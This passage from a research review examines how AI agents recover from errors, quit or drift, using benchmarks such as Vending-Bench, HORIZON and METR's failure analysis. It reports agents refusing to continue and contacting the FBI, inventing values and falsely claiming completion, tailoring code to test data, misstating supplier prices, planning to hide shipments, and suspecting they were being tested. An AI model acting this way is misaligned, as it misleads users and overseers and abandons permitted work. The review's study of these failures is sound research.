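The rankings in Letta's test also changed between clean starts and recovery. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first, with 34.8% from a clean start, to third, while GPT-5 rose to first. The workshop paper *Recovery-Bench* concludes that resistance to a misleading context is a distinct measure of performance. The rankings alone are weak evidence for this, because with only five models and low scores, a few tasks could change the order.

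Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Among their six models, those that succeeded more often from a clean start also tended to recover more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). But clean-start success ranged from 5% to 85%, and when models differ that much, the stronger one will usually do better at everything. Models of similar strength can still differ in how they treat errors, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did in τ²-bench.

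A more direct test counts only the tasks an agent can do when nothing goes wrong. Sah and colleagues ran each task with and without a fault, such as the lost payment confirmation in their subscription example. Without the fault, agents succeeded in 83.5% of 2,880 trials. When the fault was added to the trials they had solved, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. Agents that can do a task therefore often fail to recover from a fault in it, although better agents generally recover more often.

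### Finding another route when a tool fails

Some errors leave no damage to repair, and the agent only needs another way to reach its goal. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 database questions and a searchable library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The harness disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and returned a message advising it to try a different one. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. In more than half of the failed runs, the functions the agent needed never appeared in its search results. When Qwen2.5 had only three functions, all listed in its context, the fault barely lowered its accuracy. The agents knew what had gone wrong but had trouble finding an alternative among thousands of functions. Larger models were more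 accurate but lost about as much accuracy when a function failed. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. A missing tool was also the only fault that clearly reduced recovery in Kraishan's 2026 experiment.

### Errors that spread over several rounds

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) studied agents that divide a task into subtasks and run several at once, so a wrong result can affect every subtask that depends on it. Its 10,626 cases contain either an error from the latest round or errors that have spread or accumulated over several rounds. The agent has to diagnose the problem and revise its plan, and a language model grades most of its answer. GPT-4o mini averaged 42.0 out of 100 on single-round errors and 36.9 on multi-round errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only from 69.2 to 66.9. Nearly every model scored higher for diagnosis than for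 replanning. On single-round errors, Opus scored 78.9 for diagnosis and 55.2 for replanning. The two scores use different criteria, so the gap doesn't prove that diagnosis is easier. The low replanning scores partly reflect plans that took more rounds than necessary. Every model still succeeded on more than 88% of the tasks, so spreading errors often gave agents extra work without making them fail. However, a language model simulated the tools, and agents might find it harder to recover with real ones.

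### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent can't repair an error, even one it has diagnosed, if the environment provides no way to undo it. In one BFCL run, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp shares to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user it had added the company to the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, and the test requires the order book to look as though the agent had never placed one. Dokme and colleagues therefore classify the error as impossible to correct.

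That standard is strict. A real customer would probably accept a cancelled order and an honest explanation. For errors like this, the repair plan says that the agent can't restore the original state and instructs it to tell the user, limit the damage and finish the rest of the task. An agent that did all of this would have behaved well, but the test would not count this as a complete recovery.

Dokme and colleagues traced 30 BFCL runs. In nine, the erroneous action itself made the error impossible to correct, so only preventing the action would have helped. In 14, the agent could still have corrected the error when the run ended. The researchers could not determine whether the error was still correctable in the other seven.

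Agents almost never manage to repair some other errors, even though a fix exists. Dokme and colleagues first confirmed that permitted actions could restore a record an agent had deleted at each of six AppWorld checkpoints. Ten models with a repair plan restored the record in 2 of 60 runs. A deletion like this is likely to be permanent unless the harness can bring back a saved copy.

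## Why do agents abandon tasks or drift away from them?

An agent can fail even when it has everything it needs to finish a task. It may stop too early, report work it hasn't done, or keep working on something else. In the best-documented cases, the agent first made a small mistake about the state of the work, and its reaction did far more damage than the mistake.

### How common these outcomes are

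In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types, a list they call MAST. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven systems, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 15.7% for repeating earlier steps without progress, 7.4% for derailment and 6.2% for premature termination. These appear to be MAST's figures from 2025, although the paper presents them as rates in its own agents' runs. They also seem to be shares of all the failures found, not of runs, because the six rates for misalignment between agents add up exactly to that group's total of 32.3%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 36.94% for the same group, from an analysis of more than 200 runs, so the individual rates are probably uncertain too.

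Poor checking was more common than either stopping early or drifting. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of failures, and faulty work that passed a check made up another 9.1%. These types of failure are hard to separate, because an agent that hands in half-finished work has usually also failed to check it.

### Stopping too early

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine. It had to find wholesalers on the web, order goods by email, and tell a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. None of these tasks is difficult, but the agent had to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages. Its context held only the latest 30,000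 tokens, though it could save notes.

The table shows results for four models, each with five runs, and for one person who tried the task for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

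Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the person, but in one run it sold nothing.

Failed runs usually started in the same way. After ordering, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock them. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent could have waited or checked its inventory again.

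Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up instead. It wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, although it still had about half of its starting money. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could resolve the delivery problem and later stopped calling tools correctly. It kept writing that it was moving on to the next day without making the tool call to do so, and it made no working tool call in the last 1,300 messages or so.

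Current models also stop early in some settings. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic documentation in which Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A model that quits may have correctly judged that the experiment would be useless. Kowalski also distinguishes quitting by a model from limits that Anthropic places on its models, though the two can look the same to a user whose run has stopped.

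### Claiming to have finished

A false claim of completion is harder to spot than an early stop because the run ends just as a successful one would. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to look up a product detail the website did not list. The agent invented a plausible value and carried on, when it should have reported that the detail didn't exist.

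Newer models can make false claims that are difficult to catch. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a tempting shortcut. In runs that the automatic graders flagged, the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The model seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders of flagging good runs by mistake. Based on a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively estimates that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

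Some false claims are honest mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Fable 5.2's wrong numbers would probably count as lies under this rule, because the model had written the code itself. An agent that reports a delivery as complete because it misread an email would not be lying, but it would still mislead the user.

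### A derailment step by step

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in Vending-Bench lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't, and the second agent reported errors when it tried to stock them. The agent had also misunderstood its instructions. The run would end if it failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, but it thought that ten days without sales would end it. The record continues as follows:

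- **Message 190:** The agent searches the web for emergency contacts in case of a vending machine failure.
- **Message 193:** It emails an executive team to warn that the business is about to collapse.
- **Message 245:** It announces that it is closing the business. The simulation continues to charge the daily fee.
- **Message 311:** It complains about an unauthorised charge of $2.
- **Message 359:** It reports a financial crime to the FBI.
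- **Message 391:** The harness tells it to continue its mission. It refuses, because the business is "dead" and the matter belongs to law enforcement.
- **Message 411:** It writes an imitation of an entry in a federal crime database, listing $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack.

It was still refusing at message 471, and its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

The agent refused to go on when, by its own figures, it still had 95% of its money. The goods were only late, but it believed the business had closed. Much of what it did makes some sense given that belief, since a closed business shouldn't be paying fees, and taking money from one might well be a crime.

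Other runs went wrong in similar ways. In another Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began researching permits for a new site, but the problem was that it didn't know how to stock the machine. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory only once, before its goods arrived, and accused the supplier of taking its money without delivering. It then wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

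### Whether a full context causes derailment

Backlund and Petersson tested whether these failures came from the growing amount of text in the models' context. If so, agents should fail while the context is filling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 30,000-token limit on day 51 on average but kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, well before its context filled up on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length could not be the sole cause.

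That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its context until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even that would not show that a full context causes failure, because a model that writes less on each simulated day may take longer both to fill its context and to stop selling.

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more persuasive, since the amount of text it had to read stopped growing seven weeks before its sales ended. It doesn't rule out forgetting, however, because once the context was full, each new message pushed out an old one. A test of GPT-4o mini with different context limits gives some evidence against forgetting, because the model did worse when it could see more of its history.

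### How newer models run the same business

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents run the machine for a full year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

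Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. In the 2025 test, all of the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Some of this improvement may come from the harness, because the new version has better tools for notes and reminders and explains the scoring more clearly. However, the new version also puts the agents under harder conditions.

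They still run the business far from perfectly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best model's average. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending test, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Grok 4.3 averaged only $35, and we can't tell from the balance alone whether it derailed or just paid too much for its stock.

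The problems Andon Labs found in September 2026 were mostly about how agents pursue the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. These agents had not derailed, since they were still trying to make as much money as possible. Their dishonesty would count as success on a test that measures only persistence and profit.

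Even a strong model can do worse because it misreads its situation. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a benchmark that simulates running a vending machine business, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model remembered a paper about the benchmark and suspected that it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and ordered in small quantities, so it missed wholesale discounts. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers, but they don't seem to have helped it run the business.

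### How failures change as tasks get longer

HORIZON, the test by Wang, Bai and colleagues, deliberately varies the length of tasks. It defines length as the smallest number of useful actions a perfect agent would need, so a short task still counts as short if an agent takes 50 steps on it. Buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200, for example, has a length of eight. The researchers lengthen tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by combining several tasks into one.

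One study collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The tasks covered websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a few additions in website tasks, and after more additions in operating system and database tasks.

Some decline is inevitable, because even a constant chance of failure compounds over a longer task. To find out whether the failures themselves change, the researchers had a language model read the failed trajectories and assign them to seven categories, with more than one allowed per run:

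- **Failures during the run (72.5%):** misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly, and building on earlier errors.
- **Limitations of the agent's design (27.5%):** making false assumptions, ignoring an instruction that is still in the context, and losing information that has dropped out of it.

Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Among the planning errors, they single out mistakes in dividing a task into smaller parts, which agents often make early and then build on in later steps. In one memory failure, an agent set a filter to show only new products but, after a long series of pages, added a refurbished one to the basket, even though the requirement for a new product was still in its context.

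The two percentages pool tasks of all lengths, so they can't show how large the shift is. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 40 failures reached 0.61, while the model and one person reached 0.84 on 40 failures. The model may have reproduced one person's reading of the categories more closely than another expert would. An agent often plans badly because it has assumed something false, so planning errors are also hard to separate from false assumptions.

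### When to persist and when to stop

An agent that never stops will waste effort on impossible tasks, while one that stops easily will abandon tasks it could finish. For example, suppose that 80% of tasks are possible and that each step has a 5% chance of completing a possible task. The agent can't tell which tasks are impossible, and it gives up after a fixed number of steps.

| Gives up after | Possible tasks completed | Steps wasted on each impossible task | Chance the task is possible when it gives up |
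|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 64% | 20 | 59% |
| 50 steps | 92% | 50 | 24% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 100 | 2% |

The agent that gives up after 20 steps abandons more than a third of the tasks it could complete. The one that continues to 100 steps completes nearly all of them but spends its last 50 steps on tasks that are probably impossible. When it is best to stop depends on what each step costs and how much a finished task is worth. A test with only possible tasks will favour the most persistent agent, while a test with only impossible tasks will favour the one that quits fastest.

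In the vending test, prompting agents to continue helped one model but not another. Agents had no option to give up, and whenever one stopped calling tools, the harness sent a message telling it to continue. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and had begun to write a story about an agent in despair. In the story, the agent checked its inbox. Around message 1,081, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then stocked the goods and made some sales, more than 800 messages after declaring failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to the same reminders only with further refusals.

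Stopping sooner can also save effort with no downside, as it did for the small Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained to avoid loops.

A third option for an agent under pressure to continue is to fake the result. peralice raised the target score on a Terminal-Bench task about speeding up a program, so that Fable 5.2 could not easily reach it. The model tailored its code to the test data and moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. An easier target might not have exposed this weakness. However, the task already had exploitable flaws, so this was not a clean test of how the model responds to impossible work.

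None of these examples measures both sides of the trade-off for one agent. A better test would mix possible tasks with otherwise similar impossible ones. It would count how often the agent completes the possible tasks, how often it abandons them, how often it correctly reports that a task is impossible, and how often it invents a result.

### Explanations for stopping, bluffing and drifting

Agents may stop early because training has taught them to limit their effort. Chen and colleagues' results show that training can change when a model stops, and developers have a reason to discourage wasted work. If a fixed limit were the main cause, a model would tend to stop after a similar amount of work each time, but in Vending-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days in four runs and did well in the fifth. Allowing more effort also doesn't always help. In a correction to its *System Card*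 (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at the maximum setting.

A reward for submitting an answer is a more plausible cause of false claims. Suppose that training gives a model 1 point for an answer that passes, deducts k points for one that fails, and gives s points for honestly reporting that it can't finish. If an answer has probability q of passing, submitting it earns more on average than stopping when

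q > (s + k) / (1 + k)

If failed answers and honest reports both earn nothing, any answer with some chance of passing is worth submitting. If a passing answer earns 1, a failed answer loses 0.5 and stopping honestly earns 0.2, the model should submit only when its answer has more than about a 47% chance of passing. A larger reward for stopping would discourage bluffing, but it would also encourage the model to abandon difficult tasks that it could finish. If developers know which tasks are impossible, they could reduce this problem by rewarding a stop only on those tasks.

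Some evidence suggests that models bluff by choice and not just through inability. When peralice told Fable 5.2 that one task with a tempting shortcut was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it took the shortcut 7% of the time, down from 34%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 could evidently avoid the shortcut when it had a reason to. This fits the idea that models learn to do what the grader rewards, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't show where the habit came from.

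Losing the goal from the context could explain why an agent neglects a requirement late in a long task. It doesn't explain the refurbished product in HORIZON, because the requirement was still in the context. It is also a poor explanation for the worst vending runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, typically stopped selling before anything had dropped out of its context.

The best explanation for those runs is that the agent misread something early and never rechecked it. Both strong and weak models failed after assuming that an expected delivery had already arrived, and Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered when it compared the dates again. The explanation also fits Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, where the most common cause of failure was acting on an unverified assumption. But the misreading does not determine what the agent does next. After much the same mistake, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI,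 Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, and o3-mini kept announcing a new day although none had begun.

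## Did reinforcement-learned reasoning models get better at correcting themselves?

Reasoning models often stop in the middle of a solution, write something like "wait, that can't be right" and redo a step. There is good evidence that these models correct more mistakes inside their own reasoning. The evidence that agents built on them repeat failed actions less often is weaker, and the evidence that these agents recover better once an action has gone wrong is the weakest.

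### What models could do in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked four models to check their own answers without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of reviewing and answering again.

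| Model | School maths, first answer | School maths, after two reviews | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every model did worse after reviewing its work. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Under that setup, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Those questions are multiple choice, so a model that retries only when it was wrong can raise its score just by picking another option.

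Simple arithmetic shows why revision is risky for a strong model. Suppose a model gets a share a of its first answers right, fixes a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)f − ab

which is positive only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 50% gains as long as it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in maths, so it would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

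Reviewing also takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to generate more independent answers. When several copies of an older ChatGPT model criticised each other's answers, they scored 83.0% on the maths test with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### Training a model to revise its answers

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach this missing skill to Google's Gemini models. They first tried supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one, and eventually developed a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

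| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

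Supervised training failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed the mistakes the model made. As training went on, the model got better at fixing the old mistakes but worse at fixing its new ones. Second, the models learned to change their answers very little. When the training data included extra pairs of right answers, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

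Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated mistakes because the model practises on answers it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded the second answer, the model still stopped revising. On the training problems, it could earn just as much by improving its first answer and repeating it. SCoRe makes that shortcut less attractive in two stages:

1. Reward only the second answer, and penalise the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising.
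2. Reward both answers and add a bonus when the second improves on the first.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward in the second stage is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, a model earns 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, nothing for two wrong ones, and −1 for spoiling a right answer. Taken literally, this rewards a model for getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that it did so. First answers improved on MATH, and on HumanEval, a programming test, their accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 52.4%.

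Before SCoRe training, revising its answers lowered the model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points. After training, revising raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Nearly all of that 15.6-point change came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2. The programming results, from Gemini 1.0 Pro, are better evidence that the model learned to fix mistakes. The share of problems it corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share it changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

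In an experiment relevant to later reasoning models, Gemini was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only single answers. It then got 61.8% of MATH problems right on its first attempt and 59.4% after revising. The training made the model better at maths but did not teach it to revise its answers.

### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model can revise its work before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program scored each one on whether its final answer was correct and whether it followed the required format, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no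 examples of good reasoning.

This reward indirectly encourages self-correction, because a response in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer scores as high as one without mistakes. During training, the accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and its responses grew much longer. DeepSeek reported that the model also began to reflect on its reasoning, and called a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait" an "aha moment".

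In DeepSeek's example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again and squares both sides of the equation, exactly as it had the first time. The published excerpt ends before the model finds or corrects any error.

### Whether reinforcement learning created the habit

Base models already reflected on their own reasoning before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions and found a fair number of reflections, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also reports reflections in a small Qwen base model, though they occurred far less often than in a version trained on a reasoning model's output.

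R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but this did not reliably make it more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which the model sometimes reflected. For nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

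The growth in response length is also ambiguous evidence of better self-correction. The training method divided the reward or penalty for each response by its length, so long wrong answers were penalized less per token than short ones. This can push a model toward longer wrong answers. R1-Zero's wrong responses were on average about 65% longer than its right ones, although harder questions probably account for some of the difference.

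*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 still almost never wrote "wait". In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, the word went from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage that included examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 12. Models therefore seem to pick up the word from training data, and some kinds of reinforcement learning then make it more common.

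Counting how often a model writes "wait" is a poor way to measure correction, since a model can correct itself without the word or write it without correcting anything. Kou and colleagues also ran a more useful test, in which they gave OLMo-3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% for openings with an error and from 19.9% to 25.4% for correct ones.

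The trained model reacted to more errors and distinguished them better from correct steps, but it still raised many false alarms. If one step in ten is wrong, these rates imply that about three-quarters of its "waits" follow a correct step. Its accuracy on maths problems had also risen from 52% to 85%, so it may have recognised more errors because it knew more maths. In another version of OLMo-3, which had first learned from worked examples, reinforcement learning hardly changed how well words like "wait" tracked errors.

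Reinforcement learning also seems to need some existing ability to build on. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models that were weak at reasoning in Korean, then showed each trained model problems it had failed before training, along with its old wrong solutions. The models corrected between 2% and 29% of these, depending on the model and problem set, and their overall accuracy rose by at most 3.4 points. The low correction rates partly reflect the choice of problems, but the small gains in accuracy fit the view that this training strengthens existing skills more than it creates new ones.

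### Recovering from an error placed in the reasoning

If base models can already correct themselves, ordinary instruct models should be able to as well. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) tested this. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model changed a number, an operation or a phrase. The first model then continued as though the altered text were its own. In a second condition, every model continued from the same altered openings, which a different model had written.

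In one case, Llama 3.3 had to calculate overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text used 1.5. The model continued, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate", and then corrected the calculation. The table shows, for five of the seven models, the percentage of problems each solved.

| Model | School maths, no error | Error in own opening | Error in shared opening | Competition maths, no error | Error in own opening | Error in shared opening |
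|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

With shared openings, the two large instruct models did about as well as QwQ on competition problems and better on school maths. Silver and colleagues took this as evidence that training for reasoning amplifies an ability models already have.

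The comparison favors instruct models less than it first appears to, because QwQ has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5. Gemma 2, the closest model to QwQ in size, solved only 12.1% of school problems after an error in its own opening, compared with QwQ's 66.4%. R1 did far better than every other model, but it is also about nine times the size of the largest instruct model, and the researchers couldn't run DeepSeek-V3, the obvious instruct model to compare it with. The results show that models can correct themselves without reasoning training, but that training may still help.

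QwQ's results also show that self-correction can be fragile. Its score on school maths fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model wrote the opening, and whether it began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing.

A bad idea can be harder to spot than a changed number because it may not contradict anything in the question. *SteadyThought* (2026) collected responses in which a model's first approach to a problem was wrong and let the same model continue from there. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 reached the right answer 13.2% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 23.5% of the time. Both models are small, and they were tested only on problems they had started badly.

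Further training that discouraged the models from switching between ideas raised these rates to 20.3% and 26.6% and shortened the continuations by about 30%. A model that changes its mind more often is therefore not necessarily better at correcting itself.

Reasoning can also raise accuracy without improving correction. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often reasoning models and instruct models make errors, and how often they still reach the right answer after making one. On two tests with images, MathVista and MMMU, 32% to 45% of the reasoning models' responses contained a logical failure, compared with 53% to 55% of the instruct models' responses. Both types recovered from these failures at similar rates. On tasks that needed long reasoning, however, the reasoning models often did recover. In the formula for success over many steps, reasoning sometimes lowers the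 error rate e and sometimes raises the share of errors corrected, r.

Overall, reasoning models seem to correct more mistakes inside their reasoning. The evidence includes OLMo-3's response to inserted errors, R1's scores, and the Qwen3 models that stayed accurate after a history of wrong totals once reasoning was turned on. Reasoning models also show only a small blind spot for errors in their own text. Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the improvement, but the habit of self-correction usually came from earlier training.

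### Whether reasoning models repeat failed actions less

The best-known evidence about actions comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). METR sampled 31 failed runs by an agent using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. People read each run and labeled it with one reason for the failure.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
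|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

METR took the drop from 12 to 2 as evidence that models had become better at adapting to mistakes. The samples are small, but if both models were equally prone to this kind of failure, a gap this large would appear only about once in 400 comparisons. The rise in abandonment from 8 to 16 is less certain, since a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

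The two agents also used different harnesses, which is a bigger problem for the comparison than chance. GPT-4 proposed one command, and its harness ran it. METR gave o1 a different harness because the model seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to feedback. In that harness, o1 wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed it and three that ignored it, and scored all six twice. The harness then ran the command with the highest average score. A model that has to compare six options at every step is probably less likely to repeat a failing command, whatever its training.

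Giving each run a single label could also exaggerate the change. If o1 tried a failing command several times and then submitted a guess, the person reading the run had to choose between repetition and abandonment. Some of o1's early exits may therefore be loops that ended sooner. Together, the two labels cover 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32, a much smaller difference.

The table covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show what share of all attempts each agent abandoned. If GPT-4 failed 80% of its attempts and o1 failed 50%, GPT-4 would have abandoned 21% of all its attempts and o1 25%. METR also notes that o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. An agent may be more likely to submit unfinished work on a harder task.

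The timing also suggests that reasoning training was not the only cause. METR dates the improvement in recovering from mistakes to GPT-4o, which came out before o1 and is not a reasoning model. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a program, tried many times to fix it and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model either, added code in the wrong place and made several failed edits to the same file, then switched to rewriting the whole file, which worked.

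In Kraishan's comparison of models from the same family, reasoning models changed their next action after a fault more often than their instruct counterparts, which modestly supports the claim that they are better at correcting themselves. Newer models clearly repeat failed actions less than GPT-4 did. Reasoning training probably contributed, but METR's table can't separate its effect from that of the harness or of a year of other improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got stuck in loops on CodeGym.

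### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many newer models let the user switch reasoning on or off. Comparing the same model in both modes removes most of the differences that complicate METR's comparison. Several tests from 2026 have done this with agents, with mixed results.

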